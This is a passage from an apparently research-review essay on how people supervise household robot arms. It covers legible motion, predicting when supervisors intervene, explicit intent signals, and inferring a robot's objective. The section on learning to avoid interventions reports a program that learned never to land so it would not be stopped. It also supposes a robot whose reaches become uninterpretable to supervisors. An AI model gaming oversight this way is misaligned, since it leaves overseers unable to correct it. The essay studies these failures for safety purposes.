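Half of the Yale robot's planned failures were near misses, in which it aimed just beside the correct hole. Legible motion lets an observer see that the robot is heading for the correct hole, but not that the shape will land slightly to one side, and it might even reassure people. The study would have tested legible motion more fairly if all the failures had involved the wrong hole.

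Household mistakes vary in the same way:

| Mistake | Kitchen example | Effect of legible motion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The robot recognises both objects but misunderstands the request and reaches for the medicine | Reveals the mistake early, because the arm bends away from the mug |
| Misperceived object | The robot mistakes the medicine bottle for the mug | Reveals the mistake early only if the robot has also detected the real mug or another object to bend away from |
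| Poor execution | The robot reaches for the mug but will grip it badly and drop it | Reveals nothing about the grip |
| Harm along the way | The robot reaches for the mug but will knock over a wine glass | Doesn't warn about the glass, and the bend may bring the arm closer to it |

Legible motion is most useful when the robot recognises the objects correctly but has chosen the wrong one. The second case is more dangerous because the robot may not detect that there is anything to make clear. Slowing down before contact would help with all four kinds of mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how common each kind is in homes.

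### Predicting when a supervisor will worry

A robot's path can also show whether it has noticed an obstacle. A person who sees a robot heading for a chair may stop it because they can't tell it is about to turn. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues tried to reduce these false alarms by learning when each supervisor starts to worry (*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, 2018).

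McPherson and colleagues began with a safe set, all the positions and headings from which a robot can still avoid an obstacle. Engineers can calculate it from how sharply the robot turns. A supervisor has only a rough sense of this set, and one who underestimates how sharply the robot can turn will think it is in danger while it is still safe. The researchers assumed that people intervene, with some random variation, when the robot reaches the edge of the safe set they imagine.

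To estimate this mental set, the researchers first let each person drive a simulated robot for a minute. The person then watched robots approach an obstacle and chose when to step in. The program tested a range of assumptions about how sharply the robot could turn and picked the one that best fitted those moments. Robots using the learned set then turned away before reaching the point where that person would normally have intervened.

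In the final test, participants watched teams of robots that each had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. Participants could remove an obstacle to prevent a crash, but lost points for doing so. The table shows the average number of obstacles they removed per trial that the robots had already detected.

| When the robots turned | False alarms per trial |
|---|---|
| At the edge of the true safe set | 12.54 |
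| At the edge of the supervisor's estimated safe set | 7.31 |
| As if the obstacles were twice as large | 4.68 |

Turning earlier made the robots easier to supervise because it made one kind of perception error visible. A robot that kept going straight had probably not seen the obstacle. But the results of the personalised method did not differ significantly from those of the much simpler method of keeping further away from every obstacle, and participants showed no clear preference. The personalised robots also did not significantly increase trust compared with robots using the true safe set.

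The method also assumes that supervisors are cautious. McPherson and colleagues excluded people whose estimated safe sets suggested they thought the robot could still avoid an obstacle when it no longer could. These people would have stepped in too late, so a real household would need to identify them and give them more warning.

More recent work tries to predict interventions in general. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, ask whether someone would stop a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and whether they would bother if the jar were plastic. Their model makes the probability of an intervention depend on three things:

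P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot will do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is a standard curve that turns the result into a probability.

Suppose fetching the mug is worth 1, taking the medicine is worth −3, and c is 1. If a supervisor sees a 10% chance that the arm is going for the medicine, the expected value of the robot's action is 0.6, and the model gives a 27% chance that the supervisor will take over and fetch the mug themselves. If a bent path raises their suspicion to 50%, the expected value falls to −1 and the chance of a takeover rises to 84%. But if taking over is more trouble and c is 3, the chance of a takeover is only 16% at the same level of suspicion. These numbers are illustrative, but legible motion could similarly improve someone's understanding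 without leading them to act.

A robot could also ask for help instead of waiting for someone to intervene. Many systems do this when their own uncertainty is high. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that uncertainty estimates did not match the moments when a person supervising a simulated car chose to take over. It proposes learning to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene instead. An uncertainty trigger would also miss confident mistakes, such as when a robot arm is 99% sure that a medicine bottle is a mug.

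### What a robot can learn from silence

When a supervisor lets a movement continue, a robot that learns from corrections may treat this as approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that ignoring the periods without intervention wastes information, because a person who chose not to step in must have thought the robot was doing well enough. Their model accounts for the effort of intervening and for what the person expected, which improves on counting every uncorrected movement as good.

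A supervisor's silence is evidence of what they want only if they chose not to intervene. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides a general way to interpret feedback, as a choice from a set of options that reveals what someone wants, but a supervisor whose back is turned hasn't made a choice. Even attentive people can miss a robot's errors. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), some users watched a robot closely, didn't notice that it had gone wrong, and sent no feedback.

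If the paper did swap its labels, the Yale results show that 11.3% of the trials people left alone with the weak robot were failures, compared with 2.8% with the strong one. Silence would then be a less reliable sign of success with the weak robot, mainly because that robot made more mistakes for people to miss. Wang and colleagues instead advise that learning programs be more sceptical of silence when the robot is strong. The original data would need checking before anyone builds on that advice.

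People also react to robot errors without pressing a button. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied robot errors outside the laboratory and found that users reacted to nearly 98% of them. For 58% of the errors, users volunteered information about what had gone wrong. A robot that recorded only corrections would miss these reactions. But users took almost 19 seconds on average to first react, so their reactions are more useful for learning from a mistake than for stopping it.

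Corrections aren't always right, either. In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the task. A robot should treat corrections as useful hints, especially about when something is wrong, rather than as perfect demonstrations.

Training a robot only to avoid interventions can fail even if supervisors never make a mistake. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give the example of a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it only if it descends too fast near the ground. One program learned never to land, so it was never stopped. The paper measures how informative a supervisor's interventions are by comparing all the behaviours that lead to the fewest interventions. If some of these do the task well and others do it badly, the lack of a stop is weak evidence that the robot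 is doing what people want.

Their solution is to penalise interventions and keep the program close to an earlier version that already contained some information about the task. In their tests, this improved performance more consistently than penalising interventions alone, particularly when the supervisor gave little information.

The same problem could make a household robot harder to oversee. A robot trained only to avoid being stopped could learn to leave the mug on the counter, but it could also learn to reach for things in ways that the supervisor can't interpret in time. Both would reduce interventions. Keeping the robot's behavior close to an earlier policy would help only if that policy produced legible motion.

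## When people miss or misread the signal

Legible motion had its clearest benefit in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, where participants steered the robot themselves, so they had to watch it, and they knew it was heading for one of two goals. The observer model likewise assumes a person who sees the whole movement, knows which goals are possible, pays attention throughout and wants to know where the robot will end up. A supervisor in a kitchen will often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

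### Where the observer is standing

Nikolaidis and colleagues plan for a particular line of sight by projecting the robot's path and the candidate goals onto the flat picture a camera would take from the person's position, then applying the usual formula to that picture. The observer then expects the hand to take a short route across the picture rather than through the room.

Suppose the supervisor stands at the bottle's end of the counter and looks down at an angle of 20 degrees. The mug is behind the bottle, so it appears slightly higher, and the 10 cm gap between them looks like 3.4 cm. The table gives the probability, halfway through the reach, that the mug is the target, using the same assumed values as before. The two detours are equally long.

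| Hand's position at halfway point | Seen from above | Seen from the side |
|---|---|---|
| On the straight path | 62% | 51% |
| 7.5 cm to the right | 86% | 56% |
| 7.5 cm higher | 62% | 63% |

To someone watching from the side, the bend to the right is mostly a change in depth, which is hard to see. Raising the hand is easier to see, and it moves the hand towards the object that looks higher. The planner that Nikolaidis and colleagues built also exaggerated the motion upwards when the target was the further of two bottles.

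Nikolaidis and colleagues tested planning for the viewer's viewpoint online, first with a moving dot seen from the side. Across 196 responses, the path planned for that viewpoint scored higher than the standard legible path (p = 0.04). Scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot started to come down, and several people wrote that it seemed to be changing goals. In a second test, with a simulated arm and 278 responses, people named the right object only 44% of the time when the planner allowed for their viewpoint and only 20% when it didn't. If people were choosing between two objects, as in the paper's illustrations, guessing would have been right half the time, so the standard legible path may have misled them. The researchers conclude that changing the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

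Objects can also hide the arm. The planner then models the observer as guessing the hand's position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Bending the path behind an obstacle doesn't help the observer, so the planner keeps the path straight there and bends it only where it is visible. In a test with 94 responses, a dot passed behind a cover with a small window. Only the new planner sent the dot past the window, and people could tell where the dot was going better than with the standard planner (p = 0.01). Once the dot had emerged, the two paths were almost equally clear.

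A robot can do this only if it can locate the person. Amirian and colleagues designed a restaurant robot that also adjusts its route to stay within the customer's field of view. Neither method settles which path to take when two people are on different sides of a kitchen, since the clearest path may differ for each.

### Crowded counters

Suppose the mug stands directly ahead of the gripper, with the medicine bottle 10 cm to its left and a wine glass 10 cm to its right. A straight reach is the most legible path to the mug, but halfway along it the observer model gives the mug only a 44% probability of being the target. If the hand is 7.5 cm further right at that point, the mug's probability falls to 26% and the glass's rises to 69%.

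This limit matters most when the object in the middle is the wrong one. If the arm is mistakenly reaching for a medicine bottle between two mugs, it has 7.1 cm left to travel when a supervisor acts at 80% certainty. At 25 cm/s, that takes 0.29 seconds, which is too short even for the prepared supervisor with a hand beside the button.

In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real Baxter robots reach for objects, either among five in a row or among 20 packed unevenly on a table. The arm stopped partway, and people ranked the objects they thought it was heading for. One of the two motion planners, based on earlier work by Bodden and colleagues, kept the hand high and then dropped it onto the target. The new one moved the hand as if the target attracted it and every other object repelled it.

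With five objects, people guessed the robot's target about equally well with both planners. With 20, their guesses were further from the target for both planners (p < 0.0001). Some of that drop in accuracy is unavoidable with four times as many objects to choose from. The new planner did better than the older one in clutter, but people were still unsure after the first part of its reach. Many found its sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother motion or straight lines.

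Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues conclude that good results in a tidy scene don't carry over to a cluttered one. They left hand direction out of both planners because earlier results for it were unpromising. That may have been a mistake, since people in the Baxter study by Zhao and colleagues did best when the hand pointed at the cup. Unlike bending, pointing can single out an object in the middle of a row.

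A supervisor may also have different candidate goals in mind from the robot's. Suppose the wine glass is 10 cm to the right of the mug, and the planner never considers the medicine because the robot has no reason to fetch it. The planner then bends the path left, away from the glass. If the hand is 7.5 cm left of the straight path at the halfway point, a supervisor considering only the mug and the medicine would give the medicine a probability of 72%. They might well stop a correct reach because of the bend that was meant to make its goal clear.

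### Looking elsewhere

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention in the observer model by a number, λ:

P(G | path so far) = exp(−C_G / λ) / Σ exp(−C_G′ / λ)

C_G is the cost of the robot's path if its goal is G, and the sum covers all the candidate goals. When λ is close to zero, the observer is certain of whichever goal fits best. As λ grows, the observer comes closer to considering every goal equally likely. In the original kitchen scene, raising λ from 1 to 5 has the same effect as cutting the cost per centimetre from 0.5 to 0.1. Halfway along the bent path, the probability that the goal is the mug drops from 86% to 59%.

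This suits someone who half-watches the robot during a phone call better than someone whose back is turned. A person who looks away sees nothing for a while, but in the model they catch up as soon as they look back, because only the hand's current position counts. The risk for them is looking back too late. *In View or Out of View?* (2026) notes that earlier work rarely considers whether the person is watching at that moment, and proposes a robot that infers the person's field of view and reacts to it.

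Where people look may depend on how clear the robot's motion is. *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators, found that an operator's gaze can shift because they are purposefully monitoring the robot or because they are trying to make sense of ambiguous motion. A robot that treats frequent glances as a sign of good supervision could therefore mistake a confused operator for an attentive one.

### Which side, not which destination

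Goyal and colleagues ran hallway experiments to test both attention and the kind of intent a robot should show. In the first, described earlier, 45 people rated five controllers for an oncoming robot. The researchers afterward calculated how long before their closest approach the person and robot were safely on course to pass at least 80 cm apart, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot signalled | Competence (out of 9) | Time the pass was settled in advance | Robot's share of avoidance |
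|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the person's path | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The robot that signalled its destination settled the pass no earlier than the robot that signalled nothing. The fixed-side controller is the most informative comparison because its choice of side did not depend on the person or local custom. It broke the usual convention in 51% of encounters, yet it settled the pass almost a second earlier than the robot that signalled nothing. However, people's ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly across the five controllers.

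In the second experiment, another 45 people did the same task while listening to recorded passages and answering questions about them on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive controllers and the one that signalled nothing. The researchers compared them with the attentive walkers, reusing the earlier data. Distracted people reported about twice the mental demand (8.6 against 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 m/s against 1.11 m/s).

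The adaptive controllers still settled the pass earlier, by 2.35 and 1.78 seconds compared with 0.81. People also changed speed less abruptly around the first adaptive controller than around the robot that signalled nothing, but they no longer rated the controllers differently. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted, but found no evidence that it did.

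The adaptive robots also did more of the avoiding, which helps a walker whether or not they understand the signal, so the results don't establish that legible motion works on people who aren't paying attention. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of legibility from the effect of avoidance. A supervisor at the sink gets no such benefit, because an arm that bends clearly towards the medicine still picks it up if nobody notices.

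### Why legibility scores are hard to compare

Most papers that introduce a legibility planner compare its best path with one from an older planner, often for a single movement. Their scores differ in scale, in whether they measure a cost or a reward, and in whether they describe the scene in three dimensions or from the observer's view. Comparing every pair of ten methods would take 45 experiments.

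Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (*A new approach to evaluating legibility*, 2022) avoided this problem by using paths that none of the methods had produced. They designed eight reaches by hand, each towards one of three objects, filmed a real arm making them, and cut each film at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. They recruited 640 people to guess the target and took the share of correct guesses as each clip's true legibility. They then checked how closely ten published scores followed the guesses.

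Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order of the clips. Even this may overstate how well the scores work. People guess better when they see more of a reach, so a score can correlate with their guesses just because it reflects how much of the reach the clip shows. Several scores penalised long paths, so they fell as people's guesses improved. One score did much better than the rest, but only because calculating it requires asking people.

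In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches, each person from one of three angles. The angle changed how well they guessed, but most of the scores gave the same value from every angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's score also ranked the two reaches in the wrong order, with the straight one higher. Two reaches are too few to show how often this happens. But the Yale study used that score to choose its legible paths, so some of those paths may have been no clearer to the people beside the robot.

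Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a score by Bodden and colleagues from among those that don't require asking people. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues cite this ranking, and the planner they found inadequate in cluttered scenes also came from Bodden and colleagues' work. An engineer choosing a planner for a kitchen would learn more from showing a few dozen people the planner's reaches in a real kitchen than from any of the published scores.

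### Speech, text and lights

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. Within each scenario, the robot took the same route and only the signal changed.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning into a turn | 44% |
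| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Written text | 88% |

The comparison gave text and speech an advantage. They used phrases such as "turning left", and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so people hardly had to interpret anything. The researchers also hadn't optimised the body movements for legibility. Adding a second signal to speech, text or lights did not make people more accurate.

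People's confidence is more troubling for oversight. With no signal, people were wrong about six times in seven but rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body movement made them three times as accurate and slightly less confident, at 4.2. When two signals contradicted each other, confidence was no lower than with no signal. A supervisor who hears "mug" while the arm moves towards the medicine may therefore not feel that anything is wrong.

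Lights seem to work even less well in person than on video. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared a strip of coloured lights on a wheeled robot with a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. Both were tested on 100 people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum. People understood the humanoid better, and understanding was lower in the museum, especially for the lights. The lights did worse partly because colours carry little information. They pulsed red both for an internal error and for a blocked path, whereas the humanoid could ask someone to clear the way. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as errors, and a combination of signals for showing intent.

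### Adding a signal to motion

The most useful comparison for safety is between motion that already takes the person into account and the same motion with an added signal. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, had 12 people cross paths with a wheeled robot. The researchers set the robot to give way in some trials and to go first in others. It either only avoided collisions, planned its speed and direction around how the person would react, or did this planning and could also vibrate a device the person wore. One long buzz meant the robot would go first, and three short buzzes meant the person should. The table shows how often people crossed in front of the robot, which was right only when it was set to give way.

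| Robot's behaviour | Robot giving way | Robot going first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned motion and vibration | 94% | 11% |
| Planned motion only | 72% | 50% |
| Collision avoidance only | 33% | 55% |

The robot's motion showed people fairly well when they could go, but did almost nothing to show them when they shouldn't. When the robot was not going to yield, they stepped in front of it half of the time. The vibration corrected most of these errors, and people could feel it without looking. Average trust rose from 3.3 out of 7 with collision avoidance to 4.6 with planned motion and 6.6 when vibration was added. The study had only twelve participants, and they had practised with the signals first. Che and colleagues also penalised the planner for each buzz, so the robot often didn't buzz when it was obvious who would go first. A kitchen robot would also need to signal sparingly, because people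 would soon ignore one that announced every reach.

Workers who share a floor with robots seem to prefer explicit signals too. The Amazon employees that Fraune and Knepper studied asked for consistent motion, blinkers, sounds at blind corners and a sign on each robot giving its destination. None of them suggested anything like legible motion, even when they acted out the robot's part. The study did not test whether the requested signals would help, and the workers also disliked not knowing what all the existing signals meant.

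### Showing the object itself

If the robot has mistaken the medicine for the mug, anything it says about what it is reaching for will repeat the mistake. A projector could avoid this by lighting up the object the gripper is heading for, because the light would fall on the medicine whatever the robot took it to be.

Research on projection is promising, though little of it concerns arms in kitchens. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which projecting a robot's path worked better than flashing lights, and projection led to fewer errors than text or a monitor. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) is more relevant to oversight. People saw a virtual image of where the gripper planned to grasp the object they were handing over. When the planned grasp was off, they compensated by moving the object early instead of adjusting continually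 as the arm approached.

People can also misread these displays. In *Enhancing Human-robot Collaboration by Exploring Intuitive Augmented Reality Design Representations* (2023), one participant who saw a drawing of a robot arm's planned path "thought the robot was shooting cannon balls at the object". A spot of light projected on the target would be easier to understand, but a supervisor would still miss it if something blocked the projector or if they were looking elsewhere.

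So legible motion isn't necessary for oversight if the robot has another reliable way to mark its target. The precondition argument relied on motion often being the only signal, but makers can build robots that signal in other ways. Motion is still useful when there is no projector or the projector fails, and as a check on what the robot announces.

### Waiting for a yes

With all of these signals, the arm keeps moving unless someone objects. A robot could instead pause just before contact to give people more time, or wait there until someone approves.

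In the original kitchen scene, when the arm reaches straight for the medicine, a supervisor becomes 80% certain of its target with 12.3 cm left to go. If the arm paused there for 1.5 seconds, the supervisor would have almost two seconds before contact. That is enough even when the supervisor is slow and surprised and the arm stops by cutting its power, a case where the bent path could not help. However, the pause would make a two-second reach take nearly twice as long.

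If the arm waited for approval, a supervisor whose back was turned would delay the mug instead of missing the mistake. None of the studies here tested this on a household arm. The nearest evidence is that most groups of Amazon workers wanted robots to stop briefly to show they had detected a person. But approval could become a habit, and a supervisor who has approved ninety-nine good reaches will probably approve the hundredth without looking.

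An engineer might have the arm pause only before handling dangerous objects such as medicine and knives, because pausing before every cup would be tiresome. But an arm that has mistaken the medicine for a mug would not pause, and the supervisor would again have to rely on its movement alone.

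## What movement reveals about a robot's objective

A supervisor who sees a robot's arm swing towards a medicine bottle can work out what it is about to pick up. But to decide whether to leave the robot alone in the kitchen tomorrow, they have to predict what it will do when someone has moved the bottle or left a knife on the counter. They can predict this more safely if they understand the robot's objective.

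The goal of the current movement is the easiest of these to infer, because the movement soon ends and the person can see whether they guessed right. Behaviour in new situations is harder to infer, because the person has to generalise from what they have seen. The objective behind both never becomes visible. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) similarly distinguishes what people infer about a robot's behaviour from what they infer about its internal state, such as its goals or the reward it maximises.

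Legibility research mostly helps observers identify a robot's current goal. The observer model assigns probabilities to which object the robot is reaching for, such as a mug or a bottle, and assumes the observer knows what the robot is trying to minimize. Someone who correctly identifies the target of every reach may still not know whether the robot would take a mug out of a sleeping person's hand.

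### Teaching an objective by example

People learn a robot's priorities by watching it, but slowly, because most situations reveal little. On an empty motorway, a cautious self-driving car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. A passenger learns much more when the car speeds up to cut in front of someone. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had the robot search for informative situations like this and show them to people in advance.

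They write the objective as a weighted sum:

reward = θ · φ(path)

Here φ lists features of the path, such as how close the car comes to others and how sharply it accelerates, and θ gives the weight of each. A person starts with some belief about the weights and updates it after each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ)

The algorithm works out the robot's best path in each available situation and picks the situation that would most raise the probability the person assigns to the true weights. It repeats this to add more examples, stopping at ten or when no other example would raise that probability further.

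The difficult part is P(example | θ), which describes how a person reasons. A perfect reasoner would rule out any weights for which the example was not exactly the best path. People can't calculate best paths that precisely, so Huang and colleagues also tried five approximate models. In the most successful one, the person rules out a set of weights only if the best path for those weights is more than a distance τ from the example on average.

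The researchers tested the models on a simulated three-lane road with 21,216 possible situations, each involving one other car. The 161 online participants who passed an attention check watched examples chosen by one of the models. They then saw six new situations, picked which of four paths the car would take, and rated their confidence. The confidence rating counted for participants if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

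The perfect-reasoner model chose a single example, which in theory was enough. People who saw it did significantly worse than people taught with the best approximate model (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked that approximate model as the best of five using the same data, which makes the comparison look stronger than it is. The approximate model's advantage over showing people eight randomly chosen situations was not significant (p = 0.23).

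Showing both sides of a choice helped people, while the number of examples alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.03). People who had seen the car merge behind another car but never in front tended to think it would always merge behind. They did worse on merging in front than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added examples until every strategy appeared, the taught group finally beat the random one, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

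That result gives reason to doubt that a household will learn a robot's priorities by living with it. In daily routine, people repeatedly see the robot settle each trade-off the same way, which may leave them more confidently wrong about its priorities than if they had seen nothing. The study also measured only whether people could predict the car's path. They may have memorised manoeuvres without inferring any objective, and Huang and colleagues think people may partly do this.

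### Showing the moments that matter

In most situations almost any sensible action will do, so a person deciding whether to trust a robot mainly needs to see the few where it won't. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, find these with the robot's own estimate of Q, the long-term value of taking an action in a given state. A state is critical if

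highest Q − average Q > t

where t is a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose the gripper is hovering over the counter and the robot values taking the mug at 10, waiting at 8 and taking the medicine at −30. The average is −4, so the gap between the best action and the average is 14, and the state would probably count as critical. If the robot wrongly valued taking the medicine at 10 too, the gap would be only 0.67. The robot would then not show anyone this moment, and the supervisor would have to notice that it was missing.

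Huang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated driving policies with similar crash rates, about once every 700 time steps for the better policy and once every 640 for the worse. The worse policy, however, failed in some simple traffic that the better one handled. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute drive, or a selection of random states, and then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical states reported a significantly higher likelihood of taking control from the worse policy (p = 0.001).

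They were also less inclined than the other groups to take control of either policy, so the method raised trust in a flawed driver as well as a better one. In a separate study, 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. They trusted a program less if its critical states included a wrong move, but their stated trust did not fall when those states left out a whole class of dangerous balls.

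### Questions that give the robot away

Some robots learn what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that the person also learns about the robot from the questions it chooses. In their example, a robot arm has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. A person watching would conclude that the robot still hadn't learned where to stack them.

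Habibian and colleagues assume that people take whatever stays the same in both movements as settled and whatever varies as open. Their robot chooses the question with the highest value of

information the robot gains + λ × probability the person gives to what the robot has actually learned

where a larger λ puts more weight on keeping the person informed.

In one test, ten people taught a real robot arm to sort cups onto shelves, and the researchers secretly stopped it from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot asked only the questions most useful for its own learning, people were unsure what it had learned, even about the parts of the task it had learned. When it used the combined rule, they recognised that it didn't know which cup to pick up. In another task, the same people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions.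 They stopped after about six questions when it used the combined rule, but went through all twelve when it didn't.

Ten people is a small group, but the result matters to supervisors, who need to find a gap before the robot acts on it. However, the method can reveal only gaps that involve features engineers gave the robot. If "contains medicine" is not one of those features, no question will vary it.

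### Many objectives, one behaviour

Even someone who could watch a robot in every possible state, and who knew that it always acted optimally, could not work out its exact objective. This result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they are the reward functions R that satisfy

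(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π describes where the robot's choices lead from each state, P_a describes where action a would lead, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The condition means the robot could never do better by taking some other action once and then returning to its usual behaviour.

Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always satisfies this condition because it makes all behaviours equally good. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same amount everywhere also doesn't change which behaviours are best. Amin and Singh compare rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars.

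Another change that leaves behaviour alone is potential shaping:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns a number to each state, s is the state before an action, and s′ is the state after it. Suppose Φ is 5 when the robot is at the counter and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot gains 4.5 for arriving at the counter and loses 5 for leaving. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces the loss to 4.5, so the visit adds nothing overall. If it stays longer, it loses 0.5 at each extra step, and the total after discounting is still zero. Over a whole route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every route. Someone who read the shaped reward might think the robot prefers being at the counter, but it would behave exactly like a robot without the bonus.

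In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward function. Even if an observer knows every optimal action in every state, the reward could still be any function that makes those same actions optimal. An observer who sees only the routes the robot takes knows even less, because the reward in places it never visits could be almost anything that would not make the trip worthwhile. If a robot could climb the stairs but never does, its routes therefore reveal almost nothing about what it would do if someone carried it up.

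A robot that makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more about its objective than a perfect one, because how often it makes each mistake shows how much reward it loses by making it. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a robot's behaviour determines its reward function, except for potential shaping and changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the robot chooses, and a family with a few weeks of observations has neither.

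### Which ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless when all the objectives that fit the evidence lead to the same answer to the question at hand. A supervisor who wants to know what an optimal robot will do next doesn't need to know whether its reward is in dollars or cents. Nor does the supervisor need to know about potential shaping, which doesn't change optimal behavior in any environment.

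Ambiguity about a robot's objective is dangerous when the possible objectives lead to the same behavior in situations people have seen but different behavior elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because a further experiment could resolve it. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which shows that it values y and how it weighs y against x.

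Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could set up any environment would need few of them to estimate how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering direct choices between states, then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes fewer than 30 environments.

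No one can rearrange a home that freely. When the choice of environments is limited, Amin and Singh propose picking whichever one is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, and they prove that this strategy is close to the best possible. It still can't distinguish between reward functions if none of the available environments would reveal their differences.

Evidence about a robot's objective from one environment can also be badly misleading in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences change, a reward function that fitted all the behaviour in the old environment may assign that action any average reward in the new one. The result is this strong only when rewards can vary with an action's outcome, and simpler reward functions allow less variation.

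### The robot that goes round the rug

Suppose a wheeled robot carries drinks from the kitchen to the sofa and always goes round the living-room rug. It may do this to protect the rug, or because its training routes went that way. Say the straight route is 4 metres long and the detour 5, and each metre carries a penalty of 1. There is an extra penalty of 3 for crossing the rug if the robot protects it, or for leaving the training route if the robot prefers that route. The table shows the total penalty for each route.

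| Where the rug is | Protecting the rug: straight | Protecting the rug: detour | Keeping to the training route: straight | Keeping to the training route: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight route | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Rolled up in a cupboard | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| On the detour | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

With the rug in its usual place, each route has the same cost under both objectives. If the robot chooses routes with probability proportional to exp(−cost), it takes the detour 88% of the time either way, so a thousand trips wouldn't make one explanation more likely than the other. The family could predict its route very well and would always know it was heading for the sofa. Making its motion more legible would make that destination clearer without showing which objective the robot had.

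If the family rolls up the rug and the robot still takes the detour, the odds become 3.3 to 1 that it is keeping to its training route. Laying the rug across the detour is a much better test, because if the robot then drives over it, those odds are 49 to 1. The family could use an old rug for this, provided the robot would treat it like the good one.

Even then, the family would have distinguished only between the two explanations they thought of. A robot that avoids rugs because its wheels catch on them would pass both tests, then drive over a thin rug that didn't catch. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a program that does a series of tasks for a person, receives a demonstration each time it surprises them, and tries to surprise them as few times as possible. A household learns about its robot in much the same way, except that it may find out that the robot will drive over a thin rug only after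 it has done so.

### When the training objective and the learned one part ways

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for failures like the rug robot's, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended. In an early demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Shah and colleagues (2022) argued that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers specify the reward correctly.

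Robot policies now fail in similar ways. Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket, and from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that still made the grasping motion where the salad dressing usually stood after the researchers had removed the bottle. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models still tended to carry out the original task when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction from alphabet soup to tomato sauce.

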